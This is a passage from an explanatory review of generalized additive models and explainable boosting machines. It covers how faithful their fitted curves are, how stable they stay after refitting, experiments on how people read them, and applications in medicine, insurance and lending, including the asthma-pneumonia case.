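Nobody knows the true curves behind hospital or court records. Chang and colleagues therefore kept the real features of six datasets and replaced the outcomes:

1. Fit a GAM to the real outcomes, and treat its curves as the truth.
2. Use those curves to generate new outcomes.
3. Fit every algorithm to the new outcomes, and measure the average distance between its curves and the true ones.

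They repeated this with five kinds of GAM supplying the true curves, which gave 30 datasets. Each algorithm did best when the true curves came from a model of its own kind, so the researchers scored each one by its worst result across the five sources. Scores run from 0 for the least faithful algorithm on a dataset to 100 for the most faithful.

| Model | Average AUC, ten real datasets | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
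| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost stumps | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| EBM-BF | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

FLAM and the stumps recovered the true curves best. The EBM's lead over splines comes from two of the six datasets, and splines scored better on the other four. But high accuracy was a less reliable sign of correct curves for splines than for any other method, mainly when the true curves had jumps.

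As a second test, the researchers estimated bias on the real data by refitting each model to random halves of the training set and measuring the error of the averaged predictions. The stumps again did better than the EBM, though their predictions varied more from sample to sample.

In the researchers' overall ranking, where lower scores are better, the EBM comes first with 12.5 points and the stumps second with 13. Models score better in this ranking for having high feature density. Without that criterion, the stumps lead the EBM, 9 points to 11.5. Caruana, one of the researchers, also helped develop the EBM.

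### Real jumps and false ones

A model of deaths in intensive care shows why a curve sometimes needs jumps. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Both the EBM and FLAM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, so the drop was real in the data. Splines couldn't fit such a narrow drop, and their curve underestimated the risk from 300 to 600.

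The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure also had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to doctors, who probably treat patients more aggressively above those round numbers. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth spline curve, the EBM and the stumps still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The algorithm can evidently create such features from a smooth relationship, so the dips alone are weak evidence that treatment changes at those pressures.

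### Simulated formulas with interactions

A model that includes feature pairs can get its curves wrong in more ways. The Wells Fargo researchers tested this in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, using formulas in which ten of 30 features affected the outcome. Another ten had no effect but could be correlated with those that did. The table gives mean squared errors for 500,000 rows, of which noise alone accounts for 0.25.

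| Formula | Correlation | EBM | GAMI-Tree | GAMI-Net | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight pairs | 0 | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 0.307 |
| Eight pairs | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.344 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.271 | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| Pairs and two three-way terms | 0 | 0.570 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.337 |
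| Pairs and two three-way terms | 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.386 |

When the features were uncorrelated, the EBM was almost as accurate as the other two glass-box models, and its curves were similar but more jagged. Correlation between the features made a large difference. GAMI-Net, which also selects pairs with FAST, missed the same true pairs as the EBM in the first two formulas. In the third, both found every true pair, but GAMI-Net was far more accurate because it retrains the curves and pairs together at the end.

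In the third formula, two features have no effect below zero and a steadily rising effect above it. GAMI-Tree and GAMI-Net recovered this shape well, but the EBM's curves also turned slightly upwards on the far left. A reader would wrongly conclude that very low values raise the outcome. The likely cause is again that the EBM fits its curves before any pairs.

The false upturn appeared with 50,000 rows and with 500,000, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. The EBM's error bars probably wouldn't reveal it, since the curve fitted to each bag would have the same upturn.

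Several features that truly interact also had unexpected U-shaped curves in all three models, but these curves are correct under functional ANOVA when the features are correlated.

All the models had similar AUCs on the bank's mortgage records, but the EBM's curve for how far ahead the model predicts was flatter than GAMI-Tree's. Part of the effect of predicting further ahead was in one of the EBM's heatmaps, which the researchers had not purified. Several of the EBM's top ten pairs involved late delinquency, which affects only 0.2% of the records, while FAST did not select the interaction between unemployment and credit score.

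### Concurvity

Concurvity means that the curves of other features can nearly reproduce one feature's curve. The data then determine the sum of the curves much better than the separate curves.

Suppose A and B are each −1 or 1 and agree in 98% of cases. The outcome is A plus noise with a variance of 1, so B has no effect. A correct model adds −1 or 1 for A and nothing for B. A model that splits the effect evenly adds −0.5 or 0.5 for each. The two models make the same prediction when A and B agree. When A and B differ, the even split predicts 0 and the correct model predicts −1 or 1. The mean squared error is 1.02 for the even split and 1.00 for the correct model.

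In a sample of 1,000 cases, only about 20 can distinguish the two models. At 95% confidence, a least-squares fit would estimate the sum of the two effects to within 0.06 but their difference only to within 0.44.

Boosting also favours the even split at first, because it fits the shared part of the effect much faster than the difference. With unlimited data, a learning rate of 0.015 and strict rotation starting with A, the results would be:

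| Rounds | Effect given to A | Effect given to B | Error, A and B agree in 98% of cases | Error, A and B unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.015 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.002 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

After 200 rounds, so little removable error is left that early stopping could easily end the training when B looks almost as important as A. The last column shows how much worse the same model does in a population where the two features are no longer correlated.

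### A penalty for correlated curves

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) propose adding a penalty during training to discourage such splits. The penalty is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features, multiplied by a strength that the user chooses. Sharing one effect between two features increases the penalty, so the model tends to assign the effect to one of them.

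In one simulated test, the outcome depended on only one of two features. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised model selected the true feature more often than the other. When they were identical, it selected between them arbitrarily.

One test on Californian house prices compared 60 models trained with the penalty and 60 trained without it, each from a different random start. In the models without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both contributions small and the importance scores more consistent between models, but the average error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. For closely related pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the penalised models still differed in which feature they relied on more.

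In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) object that contributions can have zero correlation and still depend on each other nonlinearly. They simulated an outcome based on the smaller value of two strongly correlated features. A stronger penalty made the contributions less correlated, but each feature's own effect remained hard to read.

The penalty doesn't apply directly to EBMs or other boosted trees, because it requires a model that can adjust all its curves together by gradient descent. Siems and colleagues tested it only on neural additive models and the forecasting model NeuralProphet. A finished EBM is a set of tables, so someone could in principle readjust the table entries under such a penalty, but that would be a different fitting method.

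### Reading correlated features as a group

For boosted models, a simpler response is to accept the split and read related features together, using the group importance scores described earlier. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) shows that a group's score can differ greatly from the scores of its separate features.

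The group score can be much larger than any individual score. In a study of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents, the most important single feature was emotional stability, a personality trait. But the most important group was life events and trauma, which included 12 closely related measures that shared their effect.

A group score can also be smaller than the individual scores. In one simulation, x and z were nearly equal, and the outcome was 1 if x exceeded z and 0 otherwise. The curve for x rose steeply and the curve for z fell steeply, but for most cases they almost cancelled out. Someone who read only the curve for x would expect large differences between cases with high and low x, although z usually matches x.

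The same researchers modelled deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement among 105,336 patients. Together, features of the patient's neighbourhood, such as income and education levels, had about eight times the importance score of race. This ratio is uncertain because only 0.3% of patients (roughly 300 people) died, and because the score uses training data, so it includes any noise that the neighbourhood curves fitted. The comparison also doesn't show that changing the neighbourhood would change the risk.

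### How much the curves change after refitting

Insurers refit their models regularly, so they notice when curves move. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) measures this movement by squaring the change in every curve and heatmap for each customer, adding up the squares, and averaging over customers. If two curves move by 0.1 in opposite directions, the predictions stay the same, but the measure is still 0.02, or 0.14 after taking the square root.

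They used three public car insurance datasets, each with between 100,021 and 183,999 policyholders. On each dataset, they fitted models to a random 70% of the data, then refitted them to all of it. On the Belgian data, linear models had the most stable curves, followed by EBMs and then spline GAMs. This stability doesn't show that the linear models are correct, since a straight line can be wrong in the same way each time it is fitted.

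In the Belgian EBMs of claim frequency, much of the change between the two models came from feature values with few customers, such as very old cars and extreme latitudes. The program's choice of feature pairs was another cause, as most of the heatmaps that changed a lot were for pairs it had selected in only one model. The best settings also changed between fits, with the maximum number of bins rising from 32 to 1,024.

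The new data came from the same population and the two training sets overlapped heavily, so these changes come from the fitting rather than from any change in driving. Curves fitted to two independent samples would probably differ more.

Starting the new model from the old one's predictions roughly halved the movement in eight of nine comparisons, usually with less than 1% loss of accuracy. This makes price changes smoother, but it also carries over any mistakes in the old curves. Keeping the old settings also reduced the movement in most cases, but usually by less.

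Unconstrained ensembles have a related problem. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), changing only the random seed can swap the positions of correlated features in a SHAP ranking while accuracy stays about the same.

### Checking whether a curve matches the data

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, study the set of all GAMs whose loss is below a chosen limit, rather than only the best one. They represent each GAM as a list of bin heights and approximate the set with an ellipsoid in the space of those heights. They can then calculate the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any of these models.

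In the example with A and B, among all models with an error of at most 1.02, the importance of A ranges from about 0.5 to 1.5 and that of B from 0 to about 0.5. All models this accurate therefore rely on A, but some don't use B.

The same set can test a suspicious dip. If a curve without the dip is also in the set, the data don't require the dip. The method handles GAMs without pairs, but users of an EBM can apply the idea by comparing a few refitted models:

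- **Count the cases.** Plot the number of training cases under each part of the curve, and distrust bends and jumps where there are few.
- **Refit on other samples.** Use new random samples and seeds, and see whether the feature keeps its shape. The intervals of Fang and colleagues are faster to compute but cover only numerical outcomes and models without pairs.
- **Try another algorithm.** Compare the curve with a spline and with boosted stumps. Agreement between methods with different habits is better evidence than narrow error bars from one of them.
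- **Simulate a smooth truth.** Smooth the suspicious curve, generate new outcomes from the model, and refit. If the jump returns, the algorithm can produce it without any jump in the data.
- **Look for concurvity.** Calculate the correlations between the features' contributions. For closely related features, read the sum of the curves, or delete one feature and see how the other's curve changes.
- **Check the pairs.** Purify the heatmaps, and fit the curves and pairs together to see whether any curve changes shape.

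### Checking whether an association is causal

A curve can pass all these tests without showing what would happen if someone changed the feature. The drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332 is a real pattern in the data, but bringing a patient's ratio to 332 wouldn't produce that drop. Similarly, a pneumonia model discussed later gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death, which reflected their treatment.

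Zhang and colleagues discuss a simulation with known causes, where feature X₃ affects feature X₅, which affects the outcome. A model that used X₅ and two other features had an error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ gave 0.539, which is about as good given the variation between runs. The first model has no curve for X₃, although changing X₃ would change the outcome. Either model is adequate for prediction, but deciding what to change requires knowing how the features affect each other.

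That knowledge has to come from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one and letting them choose the features. For each curve that might guide a decision, the experts can ask:

- Did anyone record the feature after treatment began, or after the outcome was already developing?
- Do doctors, lenders or other decision-makers act on this feature, perhaps at a fixed threshold?
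- Does a spike fall on an average or default value that someone used to fill in missing data?
- Does the feature affect the outcome through another feature in the model? If so, its curve leaves out that part of the effect.
- Could something missing from the data affect both the feature and the outcome?

If the answers leave doubt, a randomised trial can estimate the effect of a change directly. Some methods can also estimate causal effects from existing records, but they depend on assumptions about the causes that you can't check from the fitted curves.

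## Experiments with people who read the models

A GAM's curves contain exactly the numbers that the model uses, but people can still misread them, like them without understanding them, or understand them without making better decisions. Experiments have measured preference, understanding and decision quality, and the results differ depending on which one the researchers chose.

### Correcting a faulty model

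Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested decisions most directly, in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (XAI means explainable AI). They asked 42 people to predict how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour. The participants all had at least a year of work experience and jobs that involved making decisions. For each case, they saw an EBM's prediction and its curves, then entered their own prediction.

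The researchers had deliberately weakened the EBM by training it on only part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130 and put implausible patterns into the curves, such as more rentals in strong winds. The participants practised on 16 cases, eight of which the model predicted badly, and got feedback after each one. During practice, one group could question an assistant based on a language model, and the other could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone then predicted new cases without feedback or help, for a bonus of up to £8, and answered questions about the model.

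| Measure | Assistant | Fixed answers | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in bikes | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the EBM alone |
| Correct answers about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

The participants' average error was 18% lower than the model's, but the curves may not be the reason. Everyone saw the curves, so there was no comparison group. Participants could have learned from the feedback, or already known that few people cycle in a gale. Because the model did badly on half of the practice cases, they may also have learned to distrust it more than they would a model in normal use.

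Participants did less well on questions about the model. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about a third of the answers on how the model behaves and a fifth of those on where it goes wrong.

Results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of help, but 42 people are too few to establish whether one is better. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 bikes in favour of the assistant to about 15 in favour of the fixed answers. That is wide compared with the participants' whole improvement over the model, which was 21 bikes. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that will include people who get no help and people who work with a black-box model.

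### Language models as readers of curves

An EBM's curve is a table of numbers, so a program can write it out as text and give it to a language model. In papers from 2023 and 2024, Lengerich, Bordt and their co-authors had language models read EBM curves, describe them and flag surprises.

Readers can easily check a language model's description against the table. If it reports that the risk of death is lowest at 20 breaths a minute, they can look up the number. Flagged surprises are harder to evaluate, because they depend on what the language model learned in training. It may point out that asthma shouldn't protect pneumonia patients, but it is unlikely to flag a false curve that looks plausible.

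The assistant in the bike experiment was an OpenAI language model that could call functions to query the EBM, but people made only modest use of it. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that users often look at explanations passively instead of exploring them, that the task may have been too simple to raise many questions, or that the EBM's graphs were already clear enough.

Earlier studies of conversational assistants were more encouraging. People using them answered questions about a model faster and understood it better than people with a fixed display. They also trusted the model more, but explanations can make people accept recommendations too readily. A fluent answer may also make someone think they understand a model better than they do.

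### What managers wrote about the curves

In another bike-rental experiment, reported in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, people found the models very useful but drew mostly shallow conclusions from them. The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience and played the manager of a fictional rental company. The researchers prepared 92 EBMs with similar accuracy but different graphs. Some had eight bins per curve and others up to 256. Each had one to three heatmaps, and some left out a feature or forced a curve to be monotone.

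Each participant rated how helpful several of these models were. An algorithm then used the ratings to choose a model for each of 53 people, while the other 55 got a random one. Each person used their model to write five insights for running the business. The researchers gave each insight up to six points for being specific, relating to the business and combining several variables.

The average score was 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one. One of the better insights was that many customers were commuters, based on peaks in the morning and evening. Most insights just described the graphs, for example by stating that Friday and Saturday were the busiest days.

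The researchers didn't grade whether the insights were correct, and a correct but simple observation earned few points, so low scores don't mean that people misread the graphs. But the high ratings for usefulness don't show that people could turn the curves into good business advice.

Tastes varied so much that the 53 people with personalised models ended up with 44 different versions, although almost everyone disliked models that forced only the wind-speed curve to be monotone. Personalisation improved neither the insights nor the ratings, so a developer can reasonably choose these settings for accuracy or stability rather than to suit each reader.

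### Doctors reviewing a risk model

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) simulated a review that a hospital might carry out before using a model. The GA2M used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Twelve doctors from a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then examined four curves and four heatmaps, half of which followed medical knowledge and half of which contradicted it.

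The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also judged whether statements about the graphs were true, such as "the risk is lowest at around 20 breaths a minute", and got 83% right. Guessing every answer would give 50%, so 83% is the score expected from knowing about two-thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%. Heatmaps were about as easy to read as curves, and it made little difference whether a graph agreed with medical knowledge.

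The doctors' median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Given how many answers were wrong, Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding.

During the review, the doctors also had to decide which graphs to keep in the model, and they agreed about as often as chance would predict (an agreement score of 0.01, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement). Some kept most of the graphs and would have treated the model's predictions with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. One doctor's approval is therefore weak evidence that a graph is safe, and a hospital would need to agree on criteria before the review.

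Making the model small enough to review reduced its accuracy. A GA2M with all 714 available features had an AUC of 0.872. The researchers reduced it to 34 features and 34 heatmaps, which lowered the AUC to 0.850. That was still much better than logistic regression on the same 34 features, which had an AUC of 0.794. Even the smaller GA2M had 68 graphs, and the doctors saw only eight of them.

The study did not compare the model with another type or measure whether the review made the predictions safer. Part of its practical value is in the doctors' complaints that they had trouble finding very narrow bins with the cursor, seeing weak effects in the heatmaps, and making sense of risks that jumped up and down with small changes in a measurement.

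### The effort of reading a curve

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much effort such jumps cost the reader. They showed 57 people 144 curves from three types of GAM, without labels, and asked them to rate the mental effort on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of turning points, meaning peaks and dips:

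effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

This formula explains 86% of the variance in the average ratings. For one feature, the three GAMs produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 turning points:

| Turning points | Predicted effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 7.1 |

The first few turning points matter most. Going from none to four adds as much effort as going from ten to 54.

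A preliminary analysis suggests that ratings of effort are related to understanding, although they don't measure it. More people made mistakes when reading values from curves that were predicted to take more effort. False jumps make an EBM's curves harder to read as well as less accurate, so readability is another reason to remove them.

A whole model has many graphs, and Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tested how well people could read them together. They compared three ways of predicting house prices from up to 12 features:

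- **A spline GAM** with a line graph for each feature.
- **A sparse linear model**, which showed a single weight for each feature it kept, all in one chart.
- **A hybrid called COGAM**, which kept the most informative curves, replaced others with single weights and removed the rest.

Each of the 398 participants saw one of the three. They studied the graphs for as long as they liked and then drew some from memory. Afterwards they saw the graphs again and answered what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another.

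Participants took longest to study the GAM and remembered its graphs least accurately, but they answered the what-if questions best with it. The linear model was quicker to study and easier to remember, but led to the largest errors on those questions. The hybrid took about as long to study as the linear model and was about as easy to remember, and its results on the what-if questions fell between those of the other two models. Participants reported about the same mental effort with all three.

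The GAM's advantage makes sense because its readers can answer a what-if question by looking up two heights on a curve and subtracting one from the other. With a linear model, they have to multiply the change by a weight, and some participants found negative weights confusing. Doctors or loan officers usually have the model in front of them, so what-if questions matter more to them than remembering the model.

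These results apply to people who are good at reading graphs. Abdul and colleagues began with 1,858 people, and only about one in five passed the screening test. In the study of turning points, 26 of the 83 recruits failed a five-question test. A bank that gives all its customers GAM curves should expect many customers to have trouble reading them.

### Interpretable models compared with black boxes

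In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared readable models with black boxes. The readable models were decision trees and linear regressions, not GAMs. The black box was a random forest, which some participants saw with SHAP explanations and others without.

The experiment had two runs, with 168 people in each. People who worked in schools saw models that predicted which students would fail. People who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person worked with one readable model and one black box. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house, then named the model's most important feature overall.

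On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model on both tasks. They were best at predicting the output of a black box, without SHAP in the school experiment and with SHAP in the property experiment. They were worst at naming the most important feature of a decision tree, because many chose the feature at the top, which wasn't always the right answer.

Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can confuse people. Participants said they found the model confusing in about a third of cases. In the school experiment, confused people were much worse at predicting the output, except with the black box that came without SHAP. But people may also have been confused because they found the task hard. The paper is inconsistent about whether people found the readable models more confusing overall.

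The two tasks were not a strong test of whether people can read a model. Everyone saw a ranking of the features by importance, so nobody needed the tree or the formula to name the most important one. Some people also misunderstood the question and instead named the feature that was most important for the particular student or house. With one answer per person and about 160 answers per group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

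The result may not apply to GAMs either. In Abdul and colleagues' experiment, people worked out the effect of a change more accurately with curves than with linear weights, and predicting a model's output takes a similar skill.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. The argument depends on three claims: interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, their explanations are faithful, and people therefore make better or safer decisions with them.

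Rudin is right to call it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, but the benchmarks showed that they often do in practice. The size of the trade-off can depend on how accuracy is measured. In the property data that Bell and colleagues used, the best black boxes and the best readable model classified almost the same share of houses correctly. But if inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses, 85% of those that XGBoost picked would actually be expensive, compared with 78% for the best readable model.

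A GAM's explanations are faithful by construction. SHAP's explanations of a black box may often be good enough, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking them by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM matches the black box's accuracy, the SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy. If it doesn't, users should be wary of them.

This reply does little to help the case for black boxes, because SHAP passes the test when a GAM is just as accurate, which is when there is least reason to use a black box. When the black box is clearly more accurate, the user has to choose between better predictions with doubtful explanations and worse predictions with exact ones. Rudin's argument from faithfulness doesn't establish how much accuracy to give up.

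Testing the third claim, about people, requires experiments, and few exist. Kruschel and colleagues note that evidence that explanations help people find a model's errors is limited. They cite a 2025 paper by Suh and others, who report that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with people.

Research on explanations in general gives little reason to assume that they help people. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* cites two meta-analyses that could not attribute improvements in people's performance to the explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones.

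Technical training doesn't remove this problem. In 2020, Kaur and co-authors found that data scientists misread and overtrusted both GAM plots and SHAP. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people who have spent a long time building a model tend to accept explanations that match what they already believe. An EBM's curve shows the model accurately even when the model has learned a false dip, and readers who know the curve is accurate may be more willing to believe the dip.

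None of these experiments measured whether people make better decisions with a GAM than with a black-box model explained with SHAP. The GAM studies had no black box for comparison, and Bell and colleagues did not test GAMs and measured understanding rather than decisions. The benefit to people is therefore neither proven nor disproven.

The argument is more convincing for reviewers than for everyday users. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that experts can check a transparent model once, and others can use its predictions without verifying each one. This requires only a few people who read graphs well and can take their time. Researchers could test the argument by planting the same errors in the training data of a GAM and a black box, giving reviewers either the GAM's curves or the black box's SHAP plots, and counting the errors each group finds.

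## Reports from medicine, insurance, lending and engineering

Most published applications of glass-box boosting, including the medical and insurance studies below, are retrospective, meaning that researchers fitted a model to old records and tested it on others. The wind-farm controller ran only in a simulation. One edited medical model was due to be used at a hospital, but the paper about it gives no results from patients.

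### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The idea was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

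The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a program that used the prediction to decide on admissions might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

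The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

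In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, and has 46 features, including age, other diseases, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also fitted a second model, described below, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both tasks:

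| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (unrestricted boosting) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M's lead on the pneumonia data is small. The test set contained roughly 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparing the models on the same patients is more precise, but chance could still explain the order of some of them.

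Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. The logistic model used categories that medical experts had drawn up in the 1990s, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same categories, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The finished model had 46 curves and ten heatmaps, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. For a patient otherwise at average risk, that lowers the predicted probability of death from 10.9% to 8.9%.

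### Repairing the asthma term

The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. The term averages zero over the training patients, so removing it doesn't change their average score. The model then gives patients with asthma the same score as otherwise identical patients without it.

That repair may not be enough. If asthma doubled the odds of death without intensive care, the correct prediction for the same patient would be 19.6%, and the repaired model's 10.9% would be far too low. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. The expert would have to use medical knowledge to decide by how much, since the records contain few patients with asthma who went without the extra care.

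Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model is less reliable, because related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could take over part of its effect.

The other curves had problems too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

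The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86, which might reflect retirement, changes in how doctors treat older patients, or overfitting. The researchers could not tell from the model which explanation was right.

The study doesn't show that the repaired model would make admissions safer, and its test data couldn't. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so a model that correctly predicts their risk *without* that care will look less accurate on them. Only a trial or good evidence about untreated patients could confirm that the repair works.

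### Larger hospital datasets

Caruana and colleagues trained the 30-day model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. It was about as accurate as unrestricted boosting, but it used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to review in full. The researchers therefore explained individual predictions by showing the six terms that raised each patient's risk most.

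For one patient, the model predicted a 93% chance of return. The six largest terms were all drug doses, including several chemotherapy drugs, which suggested a cancer that was responding poorly to treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. Moving from the average rate of 8.9% to 93% requires adding about 4.9, so the six terms account for less than a third of this patient's extra risk. The rest is spread over thousands of other terms.

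Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, carried out a stricter retrospective test. They had records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States, and they tested every model on hospitals that had supplied no training data. This matters because a model can learn the habits of particular hospitals and then fail elsewhere. These are the AUCs for four complications:

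| Complication | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe illness of the mother | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Baby's shoulder stuck during birth | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Stillbirth before labour | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.706 |

The uncertainty of each figure is between 0.01 and 0.02, so the EBM and XGBoost did about equally well. The EBM's curves also suggested that the mother's height is a risk factor, though doctors don't usually consider it important. It was the second most important feature for predicting a stuck shoulder, with a lower risk for taller women.

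The most important feature in that model was the baby's birthweight, which doctors can only estimate before the birth. The model would probably be less accurate in practice because it would have to use the estimate.

Bosschieter and colleagues also suggest handling race in a way similar to the asthma repair. A hospital can train the model with race included, so that other features don't absorb its effect, and then flatten the race curve before using the model.

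### Jumps in risk at round numbers

The asthma pattern was a problem for prediction, but patterns like it can also reveal how doctors treat patients. Lengerich and colleagues systematically searched old hospital records for such patterns.

Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 4% for each unit of some substance in the blood, and treatment brings the risk to 12% at any level. Patients with a level above 3 would benefit from treatment, but doctors use the round number 5 as their threshold.

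| Level | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Risk in the hospital's records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4.0 | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| 4.9 | 19.6% | 12% | 19.6% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 7.0 | 28% | 12% | 12% |

The recorded risk rises to almost 20% and then suddenly drops to 12%. Patients with values between 3 and 5 are at higher risk than they need to be. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve shows a rounded hump instead of a sudden drop.

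Lengerich and colleagues fitted EBMs and used two tests to find these shapes. The first detects jumps by replacing a small part of the curve with a straight line and measuring how much worse the model then fits the outcomes. The second detects humps by finding where the curve changes from rising to falling. It ignores valleys, because a healthy middle range with higher risk on both sides is normal for many measurements.

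They applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one hospital that spans about three decades:

| Feature | Pattern in the curve | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker in newer data |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Jump at 80 remains, others smoother |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three versions |
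| Creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble | Highest risk at 3 to 5 mg/dL, lower above | Stronger in the newest data |

The newest version also records treatments, which allowed a partial check of the treatment explanation. Patients received more water and electrolytes when their sodium was around 150. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These records make the explanation more convincing than the curves alone would.

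These findings don't settle the question, though. People on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, so the lower risk at high levels may partly come from a different kind of patient. Chang and colleagues found that the EBM can also produce false jumps by itself. And if the program tests for a jump on the same data it used to fit the curve, the test is biased towards finding one.

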